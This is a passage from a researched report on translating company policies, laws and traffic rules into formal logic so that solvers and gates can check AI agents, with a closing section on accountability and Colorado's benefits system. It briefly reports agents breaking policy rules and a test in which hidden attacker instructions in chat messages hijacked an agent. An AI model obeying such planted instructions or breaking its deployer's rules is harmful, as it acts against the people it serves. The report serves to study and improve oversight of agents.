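3. The pair's confidence is this count divided by the number of translations.
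4. If the confidence reaches a threshold, by default 3/3, the solver tests the pair against the policy. The answer is valid if the policy's rules and P together imply C.

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Since the customer has consented, the agent may disclose the record." Two of three models translate this as the premise "consent" and the conclusion "mayDisclose", but the third gives the conclusion as "mustDisclose". The first translation has a confidence of 2/3 and the second 1/3, so the system gives no verdict and reports the translation as ambiguous.

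This check compares translations of the chatbot's answer, not of the policy's rules. If the formal policy lacks the exception for court orders, the correct answer "A court has ordered it, so the agent may disclose the record" will not be approved, even if all three translations of it are perfect.

The solver does help with problems that are difficult for models. In one example, a park charges seniors $35.75 in the low season, and a visitor has $35.40. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the answer that this is not enough. The solver found that buying $15 worth of credits for $9 brings the total down to $35.34, even though using credits reduces the senior discount.

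Bayless and colleagues tested the system on 522 question-answer pairs about policy documents, using formal policies that no human had vetted. The answers were correct in 349 pairs. In most of the other 173, the researchers had removed a necessary condition, reversed the answer or merged contradictory conditions. The results cover three decisions for each pair, or 1,566 in total.

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,047) | Wrong answers approved (of 519) | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
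|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all must agree | 163 | 13 | 99.2% | 92.6% | 15.6% |
| Three translations, two must agree | 213 | 21 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 20.3% |
| One translation | 332 | 22 | 98.6% | 93.8% | 31.7% |
| Three model judges, all must agree | 304 | 26 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 29.0% |
| One model judge (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 560 | 81 | 94.8% | 87.4% | 53.5% |

Bayless and colleagues emphasise the 99.2%, which they call "soundness". They use the word to mean the share of all decisions, including the many rejections, that were not wrong approvals, whereas in logic a sound method never proves anything false. On their measure, a system that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved 176 answers at random would score about 96%.

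The system approved 176 answers, and 13 of these were wrong, or about one in 14. It approved only 15.6% of the correct answers. AWS advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" when it released the product. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that are right, was 42.7% in this test.

Requiring agreement reduced wrong approvals from 22 to 13, but it also reduced correct approvals from 332 to 163, so precision fell slightly, from 93.8% to 92.6%. In this test, requiring agreement made the system approve less often without making its approvals more reliable. Bayless and colleagues defend the low recall by arguing that, in regulated industries, a false approval is far worse than a false rejection. That is reasonable if someone handles the rejected answers.

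The same idea can test the formal rules themselves. *SCP-NL2TL* has a model translate each robot instruction five times and measures the size of the largest group of equivalent formulas. With GPT-5.2 translating into signal temporal logic, 77.8% of the inconsistent translations were wrong, but so were 37.5% of the consistent ones. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because 114 of the benchmark's instructions appear with conflicting reference formulas.

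Checking whether the translations agree can thus catch a misplaced bracket or an "or" that becomes "and" in one translation out of five, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. Comparing the back-translation with the instruction catches some of these consistent errors. Agreement alone gave wrong formulas a worse score than correct ones 66% of the time, compared with 63% for back-translation alone and 71% for the average of the two scores.

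### Vetting and tests

Subject experts can correct errors that every model makes, and people with authority over the policy can settle what it means. Bayless and colleagues studied this with the refund policy of the airline Ryanair.

The policy begins with a broad statement that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Later sections list exceptions, but the automatic formalisation did not connect them to the opening statement. It produced, in effect, these two rules:

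- operated ∧ ¬travelled → ¬refund
- deniedBoarding → refund

One rule requires a refund for a passenger whom the airline turned away from a flight that operated, and the other forbids it. When a test question described such a passenger, the system returned "impossible" and named both rules. A general search for contradictions could miss this conflict, because the two rules are consistent if no such passenger exists. A missing priority in the example rule causes the same kind of conflict.

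Other problems were in the policy itself, so translation cannot resolve them. The policy says passengers may get a refund if a flight is delayed by at least five hours, but does not make clear whether this includes passengers who flew anyway. It also does not make clear what happens when a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it.

The researchers compared the formal policy before and after vetting on 62 test items. Some items repeated statements from the policy, and others were question-answer pairs written by a language model or by three people. Before vetting, the system approved 11 of the 44 correct items and 2 of the other 18. After vetting, it approved 20 of the 44 correct items and none of the other 18.

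The improvement is plausible but uncertain. Only about a third of the tests were held out, so the reviewers could have used the rest to fix cases that later counted toward the result. The vetted policy made no errors in twenty approvals, but at the 95% confidence level its true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. It also failed to approve more than half of the correct items.

Vetting this one policy took several person-hours. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. Reading those rules once, at two minutes each, would take about 49 hours. Readers would probably also misunderstand some of them, as the experiments on formal rules in an earlier section suggest.

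Software can reduce this work. The AWS system reports variables that no rule uses and prints the rules in template English. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* also describes two kinds of tests that the system offers. Generated scenarios test the rules by having a solver construct a situation that the rules allow, and a person then decides whether it should be possible. Question-and-answer tests also involve translating ordinary language, so a failure can come from the rules or from the translation.

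If a draft of the example lacks the exception for court orders but its schema contains "order", a scenario might describe an agent that has a court order and still may not disclose the record, and a privacy expert would object. But scenarios use only the variables in the schema, so if the translator never created one for the time of notice, no scenario will mention the deadline.

Questions taken from the source document can fill this gap. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025), the product also creates tests from the document it formalised. Such a test could cover notice after 30 hours even if the formal rules omit the deadline. But if a similar model writes the expected answers, it may repeat the misreading that caused the error.

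AWS's current documentation describes another aid, a fidelity report that the product generates along with the formal policy. The report divides the source document into numbered, single-fact statements and links every rule and variable to the statements that support it. A coverage score from 0 to 1 indicates how much of the document the policy represents, and an accuracy score indicates how faithfully the rules represent it. Each rule also has its own accuracy score and a justification for it. AWS intends the report for experts who do not read formal logic.

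For the example, the statements might be "An agent may not disclose a record without consent or a court order", "The agent must notify the customer of a disclosure" and "The notice is due within 24 hours". If no rule links to the last statement, the expert can see that the deadline is missing. A rule that links to no statement may be an invention. The links help less with misreadings, because a rule that requires both consent and a court order would link to the same statement as the correct one. The expert would have to notice the error in the rule itself or rely on the rule's score.

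### Statistical guarantees

The methods above can identify doubtful translations, but they do not limit how many errors get through. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, can set such a limit if enough examples with known answers are available. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to translating robot instructions, such as "Never pick up crate 8", into linear temporal logic.

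The system builds a formula one symbol at a time. At each step, it prompts GPT-4o ten times for the next symbol and keeps every symbol whose share of the valid answers reaches a threshold. If only one symbol remains, the system adds it to the formula. If several remain, it prompts a second model, DeepSeek-V3, in the same way and keeps the symbols that reach the threshold with both models. If more than one symbol still remains, a person chooses.

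The researchers set the threshold using 200 calibration tasks with known formulas. For each task, they find the lowest share that either model gave to the correct symbol at any step. For a target of 95%, they choose a threshold that this lowest share reaches in at least 191 of the 200 tasks. If a new task from the same source is added and all 201 are ranked by lowest share, the new task is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that its correct symbols all reach the threshold is at least 191/201, or just over 95%. When they all do, the correct symbol at each step is either the only one left or among the options shown to the person.

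The theorem guarantees that the final formula is correct with at least the target probability, under these assumptions:

- New tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks.
- The number of queries and the other settings stay the same.
- The person always picks the correct symbol when it is among the options.

Sundarsingh and colleagues checked the resulting formulas by hand. The last column gives the results with the old calibration on unfamiliar tasks, such as relaying messages or greeting people.

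| Target | Correct formulas | Tasks that needed a person | The same, without the second model | Correct formulas on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 30% | 79.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 36% | 80.5% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 36.5% | 84.5% |

Success rates are close to the targets on familiar tasks, where the second model also saves people a lot of work. On unfamiliar tasks, the success rate was only 84.5% even with a 99% target. A company that calibrated the system on its refund rules therefore could not assume that the guarantee covers its privacy rules.

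The guarantee also depends on how the people who wrote the calibration formulas read ambiguous sentences. For example, one instruction told a robot to avoid a region until it reached a certain street "while" delivering an item. The researchers counted one reading of "while" as correct and another as wrong. They acknowledge that performance may suffer if users read such sentences differently.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to an average and does not show which formulas are wrong. A policy of 100 rules translated at a 95% success rate would contain five wrong rules on average. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 100 rules were right would be about 0.6%.

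*SCP-NL2TL* uses a related technique to decide whether to accept a finished formula or return none. It limits the probability that a formula is both accepted and wrong, counted over all instructions. Like the "soundness" of the AWS system, this measure improves with every refusal. At a limit of 10%, the system accepted 34.7% of the instructions for signal temporal logic, so the guarantee would allow up to 29% of the accepted formulas to be wrong. When the calibration data cannot support the chosen limit, the system accepts nothing, as happened with linear temporal logic at the 10% limit.

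The system also has a filter that rejects unfamiliar instructions. When the researchers calibrated it on instructions of medium difficulty and tested it on the hardest ones, the filter reduced the rate of accepted errors from 12.3% to 7.6%. It works less well when new instructions resemble those used for calibration but cause more translation errors.

### Cost, effort and blind spots

| Method | Computation | Human work | Errors it is likely to miss |
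|---|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison | Two model calls per rule | Reviewing the rules it rejects | Errors that the English description hides |
| Clause-by-clause scoring | Forty scoring calls for five candidates, plus the descriptions | Answering an occasional question about a test case | Subtle changes within a clause |
| Agreement among translations | Three to five translations and a solver | Handling texts on which the translations differ | Mistakes that all the translations share |
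| Vetting and tests | Little, apart from generating and running tests | Several hours for one refund policy | Cases that nobody tests, and formulas that reviewers misread |
| Conformal translation | Ten or more calls per symbol | Writing about 200 correct formulas, then choosing symbols | Individual errors within the permitted rate, and new kinds of rules |

Blind comparison takes the least work to start with, and a privacy expert can easily review its results. Conformal translation takes the most work. The first sentence of the example has about eleven symbols, including brackets and an end marker, so translating it would need at least 110 calls. The 200 calibration formulas are a bigger obstacle, because few companies have that many rules of one kind, let alone correct translations of them. The AWS check repeats its translations for every answer, which took 5 to 15 seconds on average in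 the version that Bayless and colleagues tested.

For a single policy, the available evidence favours running the automatic comparisons first, then having experts review the rules on which the comparisons disagree, exceptions that appear in distant sections, and concrete cases. Experts should also review some rules that passed every check.

None of these methods checks whether a predicate is true when it should be. In an AWS example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. If the policy has no variable for fake notes, the system may approve the claim, although it will probably list the fake note as something it could not translate. The example rule might not produce even that warning, because its formula can pass every test in the table when "consent" means only a ticked box.

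## What is verified when an agent is checked against formal rules

Suppose an agent has worked for a month under a formal version of the example rule. A solver goes through the log and finds that every disclosure satisfies the formula. The company can conclude that the agent followed the written rule only if three things are true:

1. The log satisfies the formula.
2. The log is correct about what happened.
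3. The formula means the same as the written rule.

The solver proves only the first claim. If either of the others is false, the proof is still valid, but the agent may have broken the rule.

A formula that misstates a rule can still be useful if it is known to be too strict or too lax. Suppose a rule requires either consent or a court order before records are disclosed, but the formula requires both. An agent that satisfies the formula also obeys the rule, so a log with no reported breaches is good evidence of compliance, although a reported breach may not break the rule. If the formula is too lax, reported breaches are real, but their absence is only weak evidence of compliance.

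### Results that depend on the encoding

He and colleagues found no violations in their agents' runs, meaning that the runs breached none of the 24 formulas for airline service, 33 for retail and 41 for work with files and documents. Encoding each set took a few hours. While auditing the results, the researchers found that some formulas misrepresented the policy and others were missing, and they corrected the sets.

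*NOMOS* shows that a measured violation rate can depend heavily on the rules used to measure it. Its gate checks an agent's calls against rules that a language model compiled from a policy, and a separate set of hand-written rules measures violations. In retail, 3.3% of the data-changing calls that the gate let through broke a hand-written rule. An audit then found that the hand-written rules missed some refunds to the wrong card and some exchanges of an item for itself. After the researchers added two rules, the violation rate for the same calls rose to 6.9%.

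The interpretation of a single clause had a larger effect. The airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a booking. Without the gate, an agent broke the policy in 66.3% of its data-changing calls if every change needs its own "yes", and in 36.8% if one "yes" covers several changes announced together. With the gate, the rate was 2.6% under both readings, so the gate reduced violations either way, but the size of the reduction depends on the reading.

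### One request, three translations

A running system translates the written rule into a formula once. For each request, it translates the situation into facts and then the verdict into an explanation.

Suppose an insurer asks an agent for a customer's record. No court has ordered the disclosure, so the agent asks the customer whether she consents. She replies, "My insurer says I gave consent for this. What exactly would you send them?" A language model reads the chat and records that she has consented.

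| Translation | Result | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule into formula | disclose → (consent ∨ order) | Yes |
| Situation into facts | consent is true, order is false | No, she repeated what her insurer told her and asked a question |
| Verdict into explanation | "The agent disclosed the record because the customer had consented." | It matches the formula and the recorded facts, but it is false |

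Because consent was wrongly recorded as true, the formula is satisfied and the gate allows the disclosure. Rechecking the formula would not catch the mistake, because the formula is correct. Auditing the log would not catch it either, because the audit would use the same wrong value. An explanation that quoted the customer's message would reveal the mistake to anyone who read it.

A wrong formula gives the same wrong result in every case of the same kind, and one correction fixes them all. Errors about facts keep occurring even when the formula is correct. If the model wrongly finds consent in 1% of chats where the customer has not given it, 10,000 such chats will lead to about 100 forbidden disclosures.

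Simple tests for facts can fail too. In *NOMOS*'s banking rules, most changes other than payments count as requested if the user's messages contain a verb such as "update". The test establishes that the user asked for some change, but not which one. A similar test for the word "consent" would have accepted the customer's message above.

*PolicyGuard* (2026), a system for reviewing documents, has a language model answer a narrow true-or-false question for each basic statement in a formula. Compliance is then computed from the answers using the formula. When the system misses a breach, a repair step determines whether the formula or the question caused the error. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) avoids interpretation where possible. Ordinary software asks the user for confirmation before a sensitive call, so the model does not have to judge whether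 the user agreed. In the example, this could be a button labelled "Send my record to this insurer".

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a policy has 50 rules and each formal version is faithful with probability 0.95. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 50 are faithful is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

For a 90% chance that all 50 rules are faithful, each rule would need about a 99.8% chance of being faithful. Kaewsawee and colleagues cite accuracies of 75% to 85% for earlier work on extracting rules. At 85% per rule, the chance that all 50 are right would be about 0.03%.

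But errors are unlikely to be independent. If ten rules use the predicate "consent" and its description is wrong, all ten are probably wrong. A model that mistranslates "within" as "<" will tend to do so in every deadline. Sartor, Francesconi and Wyner warn in *Using LLMs to Develop Legal Rule Ontologies for Compliance Checking* that when rules are added step by step, an error in one can spread to later rules that share its classes or properties.

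If the 50 rules fall into five groups of ten, and the rules in each group are either all right or all wrong, the probability that every rule is right is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Without any assumption about how errors are related, it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. The expected number of wrong rules is 2.5 in every case. Shared causes of error make a perfect set more likely, but when an error does occur, many rules may be wrong at once.

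A single request usually involves only a few rules. If three rules apply, each faithful with probability 0.95, and the system needs four facts, each correct with probability 0.98, the chance that all seven are right is about 0.79, again assuming independence. The verdict will be right somewhat more often, because some errors don't change it. For example, misreading the chat doesn't affect the verdict if a court has ordered the disclosure anyway.

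### Errors that block and errors that allow

If the system refuses whatever no rule permits (default-deny), the company writes "permit disclosure if there is consent" and "permit disclosure if there is an order". If the system allows whatever no rule forbids (default-permit), the company writes "forbid disclosure if there is neither consent nor an order".

| Error | Default-deny | Default-permit |
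|---|---|---|
| The translator misses the whole rule | Blocks every disclosure | Allows every disclosure |
| The system has no information about consent or an order | Blocks the disclosure | Allows it, if the prohibition applies only when the program knows that both are absent |
| The exception for consent covers anyone with an account | Allows forbidden disclosures | Allows forbidden disclosures |
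| The system wrongly records consent | Allows a forbidden disclosure | Allows a forbidden disclosure |

Default-deny turns missing rules and missing facts into refusals, but it does not protect against false facts or overly broad exceptions. *NOMOS* uses both preconditions, which block a call until the required fact is present, and prohibitions, which let a call through if the fact that would trigger them is missing. Its compiler therefore prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

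Wrongful refusals can be a serious problem, even though customers tend to report them. In one *NOMOS* test, an agent worked in a simulated office chat system where some messages contained hidden instructions from an attacker. One compiled rule never took effect because it checked for an argument that the tool did not have. Replacing it with a broader rule reduced successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

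Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) report in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that, in field testing, overly strict policies lead developers to switch protection off entirely. Errors that block harmless actions can therefore leave an agent with no protection against harmful ones.

### Turning company policies into gates

Several tools from 2025 and 2026 have a language model write the rules for such a gate, and their results show why the rules need checking. Without its checks, *NOMOS* would have produced 8 unworkable rules out of 14 for airlines and 3 out of 5 for retail. One retail rule blocked every tool, including the two used to identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer, so every conversation would have stalled.

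*NOMOS* finds such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments, which needs neither a solver nor a language model. The comparison cannot determine whether a rule has the right meaning. In a test with a telephone company's policy, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a well-formed rule that banned payment requests while a bill is overdue. The researchers caught the error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs.

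Mondl and colleagues generated rules from an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records, then replayed recorded runs through them. In one set of runs on ordinary tasks, the agent already worked under hand-written checks for 23 of the 88 rules, but the generated rules still blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which it tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rate to broader coverage of the policy, and they may be right, since two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before each change. However, an overly strict translation would produce the same result, and the experiment did not measure whether the agent could still do its job under the generated rules.

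### Cedar policies in AgentCore

Mondl and colleagues wrote their rules in Cedar, an open-source language for access policies. Amazon's AgentCore, a platform for running agents, also uses Cedar. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), users write a policy in ordinary language and the service converts it into Cedar. A gateway then checks every tool request against the policy and denies any that no rule permits. A rule that forbids an action overrides any that permits it.

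According to *AutoCedar* (2026), Cedar's validator checks the names in a policy against the schema, so it does not catch a misstated limit. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, refunds must be "limited to $500 or less", but the Cedar condition is `context.input.amount < 500`. Under default-deny, the gateway would wrongly refuse a refund of exactly $500. The reverse error, translating "less than $500" as "≤", would wrongly allow that refund.

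Cedar evaluates each request on its own. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes Dogwood, an extension whose policies can also refer to earlier events in a session. For example, a Dogwood policy could permit a disclosure only if the customer had confirmed it within the last hour. The authoring service splits a document into single rules, sets aside those it cannot express, translates the rest, and sends the translations to the validator. It returns each policy next to the sentence it came from. AWS states that validation does not confirm that a policy matches its author's intent.

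AWS's own examples show how much is left for a reader to check:

- A limit of $2,500 becomes `amount <= 2500`. If the tool counts in cents, the real limit is $25.
- A cap of $50,000 on the amount "transferred" in 12 hours counts attempts. If a transfer of $30,000 fails, the gateway will block a second try, although no money has moved. AWS considers this the safer reading.
- A ban on dispute descriptions that contain a Social Security number calls a separate detection service and applies if its confidence is at least 0.2. The rule is formal, but the fact it depends on is an estimate.

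The service also sets aside rules that require an action rather than a verdict, such as the example's duty to notify. This is better than producing a policy that passes validation but enforces a different rule. According to AWS, a company can also run a policy in a mode that only logs its decisions, which would reveal many wrongful refusals before they affect customers.

### Policy-as-logic

*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) evaluates a system in which a language model supplies the facts and a solver applies the rules. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each policy once into answer set programming. A smaller model, shown the schema but not the policy, then extracted the facts for each question. A solver derived the result, and fixed code turned it into an answer such as a baggage fee.

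Nair and colleagues compared this with giving the smaller model the whole policy and asking it for the answer directly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Where they tried two prompts for the direct method, it shows the better result.

| Model | Airline fees: direct / logic | Income tax: direct / logic | Basketball transfers: direct / logic | Workplace conduct: direct / logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
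| GPT-OSS-120B | 38 / 100 | 10 / 31 | 25 / 48 | 95 / 96 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7 / 94 | 7 / 31 | 39 / 50 | 96 / 94 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 7 / 97 | 3 / 31 | 32 / 49 | 96 / 97 |
| Granite-4.1 8B | 1 / 61 | 0 / 31 | 32 / 36 | 96 / 93 |

Logic helped most with the airline's fees, which depend on weights, sizes and fixed prices. It also made answers more stable. When Nair and colleagues reworded the questions, for instance by adding distractions or a frustrated tone, GPT-OSS's accuracy on fees fell from 100% to 98% with logic and from 38% to 27% without it.

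Formal logic made no consistent difference on workplace conduct. Rules such as "Do not work under the influence of drugs or alcohol" require almost no reasoning once the facts are established. The model that extracts those facts makes the important judgement, as did the model that read the chat in the disclosure example.

The tax results may reflect an incomplete translation. Four models of very different ability all scored 31% with the same formal program, which suggests that the program, rather than the extraction of facts, limited the score. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translations. The airline program allowed more than one answer for 94 of the 300 questions because the policy did not determine which bag travels free. The researchers told the solver to choose the cheapest option, which is reasonable but is their own addition to the policy.

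The comparison also favours logic because a frontier model wrote the formal rules, while much weaker models answered directly. The results support having a strong model translate a policy once so that cheap models can apply it many times. They do not show that a strong model would do badly if it read the policy itself.

### Traffic rules for automated vehicles

Automated vehicles get most of their facts from sensors rather than conversations. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys work that translates German and international traffic law into temporal logic so a program can check a planned path against the rules. *SanDRA* (2025) uses such formulas to check the decisions of a language model that drives. It keeps the rules out of the prompt because the model might interpret them ambiguously.

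One of its rules comes from the German road traffic regulations. The distance to the vehicle ahead must "generally" be large enough to stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. The formal version calculates this distance from the vehicles' speeds and an assumed maximum braking rate for each, and has no obvious counterpart for "generally".

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the program uses assumed braking rates of 10 m/s² for the front car and 8 m/s² for the rear car. Stopping from speed v at braking rate a takes a distance of v²/2a, which is 45 metres for the front car and about 56 for the rear car. If reaction time is ignored, a gap of 12 metres satisfies the formula. But if a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 5 m/s² while the front car, on better tyres, still brakes at 10, the rear car needs 90 metres to stop and the safe gap is 45. With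 a gap of 12 metres the cars would collide, even though the proof is correct under the assumed braking rates.

Whether a traffic rule is mandatory or advisory can also be hard to represent. Sartor and colleagues formalise Britain's Highway Code, where "MUST" marks a legal requirement. Breaking a "should" rule is not in itself an offence, although a court may consider it when deciding liability. Their system classifies each situation as compliant or violating, and a car that ignores a "should" rule does not fit either class well.

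*Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reports that a 2024 system based on GPT-4 translated only 72.91% of traffic rules correctly. Newer models would probably do better.

### Letting a model apply the text

The alternative is to leave the rule in ordinary language and have a language model apply it. This avoids the translation into logic and its errors. The model can consider the purpose of a rule, a customer's tone and circumstances that no schema includes. In the disclosure example, a good model checking whether the customer had agreed to that specific disclosure might well notice that she had not. When the policy changes, the company only has to edit the text.

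The simplest way to enforce a policy is to put it in the agent's prompt, which *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls "Pretty Please enforcement". Hong and colleagues tested this approach on airline service tasks and counted violations of rules that software could have enforced. GPT-4o broke at least one such rule in 52% of tasks, and GPT-5 did in 20%. Models have improved since, but a lower violation rate still doesn't guarantee compliance. AWS argues in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* that security designs should treat the model as untrusted, because it can make mistakes and attackers can influence it through the text it reads.

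With formal checks in place, Hong and colleagues' agents broke none of these rules, but this was guaranteed because the same checks both blocked calls and defined violations. The benchmark for in-car assistants is more informative because it separately measures compliance with the whole policy, based partly on a model's judgement. Compliance on this measure rose from 83% to 97%. The share of completed tasks also rose, from 59% to 72%, probably because a blocked agent receives an error message and can try something else.

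A separate model can also judge each action before the agent takes it. In He and colleagues' airline tests, this raised the share of tasks without a violation from 64% to 76% for GPT-5.4-mini, but left it at 82% for Claude Opus 4.6. The formal system reached 100% with both models, as measured by its own formulas.

*NOMOS* found a smaller difference between the formal gate and a judge that read the whole conversation before every data-changing call. Agents completed 47.2% of airline tasks with the judge and 47.6% with the formal gate. The judge made the average conversation take 74% longer, and performance fell when a weaker model was used as the judge. Where a strong model is affordable, these results give little reason to prefer formal rules for task success alone. The advantage of formal rules is that the same facts always produce the same verdict, for a reason that an auditor can inspect.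 A model that writes formulas and then reports a verdict without running the solver, as in the contract experiments, lacks this advantage.

Each approach can find errors that the other misses. In an audit for *NOMOS*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the hand-written rules disagreed about 77 of 159 calls. The model was wrong about the facts in 30 of these. For example, it classified bookings made 23 hours earlier as past a 24-hour cancellation deadline. The hand-written rules missed a violation in 3 cases, and nearly all the other disagreements were differences of interpretation.

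In another check, however, the model's output revealed an error in both sets of formal rules. The airline forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets passengers upgrade the cabin if the flights stay the same. The compiled and hand-written rules both blocked these upgrades. In a test on 228 calls that the compiled rules refused, the hand-written rules also refused every call, so comparing the two could not reveal the mistake. The model, which was given the full policy, classified some of the upgrades as allowed.

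Hong and colleagues recommend using different checks for different types of rule. They judged that software could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%) in three benchmarks, mostly with simple checks on tool calls. The others concerned things like tone, invented information, or whether a customer had "explicitly" asked for compensation. A company could replace the last test with an exact match for the word "compensation", but a customer who wrote "I want something for the delay" would then get nothing. Hong and colleagues suggest using model judges where the drawbacks of such rewording are too great.

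The two approaches can also work together within a single rule. *PL-Guard* (2026) translates policies into ProbLog, a logic language in which facts can have probabilities. Such a system can assign a probability to a doubtful "consent" instead of treating it as true. A company could require a probability of at least 0.99 before a disclosure and have the agent ask the customer again if the estimate is lower.

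For the example rule, a reasonable design would set "consent" only when the customer presses a button that names the recipient, and use a formal gate to allow or block the disclosure. A language model could then check the conversation for signs that the customer misunderstood the request or changed her mind. If the model can only block disclosures, its mistakes will cause delays and unnecessary questions, but they cannot release a record that the gate would have blocked.

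## Who answers for a wrongly translated rule

Suppose the translator of the example rule left out the exception for court orders, so the agent works under disclose → consent. A court then orders the company to hand over the record of a customer who has not consented. The gate blocks the disclosure, and the agent replies that company policy forbids it. The company misses the deadline and pays a fine, and the person who needed the record as evidence goes to trial without it.

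Anyone who wants to hold somebody to account for this has to find out:

- which rule the agent applied
- whether that rule matched the written one
- who chose that reading of the text
- who must correct the rule and make up for the harm

A log entry that names the formula and its version identifies the rule the agent applied, and comparing that rule with the source text shows that the formula omits the court order. But the formula doesn't explain the omission. The translator may have overlooked the phrase, or a manager may have decided that the legal department should handle all court orders. Only a note written at the time of the translation can show which happened, and even complete records don't determine who has to pay.

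### Dividing responsibility for the missing court order

| Party | Part in this case | When it should answer for such an error |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the text | Wrote "or a court has ordered it" | If the wording is ambiguous, as with the duty to notify |
| Translator | Left the phrase out | If a competent person had enough time and information to get it right |
| Approver | Approved the formal rule | If the approver had the source text for comparison |
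| Deployer (the company) | Enforced the rule on real requests | Always, towards the court and the people affected |
| Vendor | Sold the translation tool and the gate | If the tool does worse than the vendor promised |

A language model cannot pay a fine or lose its job, so when one mistranslates a rule, the people who chose it and decided how much of its output to check have to answer for the error. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions an American state agency which claimed that its benefits system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules". If one of those rules is wrong, the agency still has to answer for it, because it put the system to work.

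How much blame the approver deserves depends on what the company showed them. An approver who saw the policy next to an accurate back-translation of the formula should have noticed that they differed, but one who saw only the back-translation had no way to notice.

Vendors tend to limit their promises. AWS, for example, leaves it to the customer to check that a validated policy matches its author's intent.

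It seems best for the company to answer to outsiders for the whole error, because it decided to enforce the formula and can switch it off, while the court and the customer cannot find out whose mistake it was. The company can then try to recover the cost from a consultant or vendor. But a vendor has little reason to improve its translations if the companies that buy them bear every loss, so a careful company would negotiate a contract that makes the vendor share the cost of some errors.

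### Colorado's benefits system

The Colorado Benefits Management System went live in September 2004. It determined who qualified for food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. State programmers wrote the eligibility rules into tables, and the company EDS built and ran the software that applied them. Eligibility workers reviewed the results and issued the final decisions.

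The legal scholar Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between its launch and April 2007. Some of them were:

| Rule in the system | Rule in the law |
|---|---|
| Patients with breast or cervical cancer lose Medicaid above certain income and asset limits | No such limits |
| Pregnant women get no Medicaid if they are "not in an approved facility" | No such condition |
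| People with past drug problems get no food stamps | A drug conviction matters only if the court found misuse of food stamps |
| Phone bills do not count as a household expense | Phone bills count |
| College students get food stamps however little they work | They must work at least 20 hours a week |

Most of these rules add a condition to the law, while the last one omits a condition from it. Citron suggests that programmers may also be tempted to leave out complicated exceptions. For example, federal law limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions, and a programmer may be tempted to encode only the three-month limit. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) traces wrong benefit rules more often to mistakes or inattention.

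The errors came to light because there were so many of them. Newspapers reported on patients who had lost their coverage, a legal centre filed a class action, and auditors examined the system. In 2006, state auditors found at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications and 41% of the Medicaid cases they sampled. Some of these errors may have come from facts that workers entered wrongly rather than from wrongly translated rules, but the system did not record the facts and rules behind each decision, which would have shown the cause. Citron's examples come from notes on successive corrections, so they cannot include wrong rules that nobody had found.

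The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. One family received 71 conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months. Colorado's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. According to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), the state repaid $9.4 million to the federal government in 2008 because of errors in processing food stamps.

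Programmers corrected the rules one at a time, sometimes very slowly. The *Denver Post* reported on the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, but programmers did not fix it until March 2007. Meanwhile, workers entered fictitious data to get correct results, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. A workaround may get one person the right benefit, but it leaves a false record that will mislead anyone who later audits the case. The state also could not easily find the people it had wronged, because the system could not list those it had refused or cut off.

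It was just as hard to learn who had chosen a reading of a rule. The system required workers to enter whether an applicant for food stamps was a "beggar", a question that appears in neither federal nor state policy. Citron requested the tables and any accompanying notes but received only the list of corrections. She could not tell whether a programmer or an official had added the question.

The workers who reviewed the results were well placed to catch errors but missed vast numbers of them. Citron attributes this to automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. Officers who hear appeals are probably prone to it too. She proposes that they explain in writing how far they relied on the computer.

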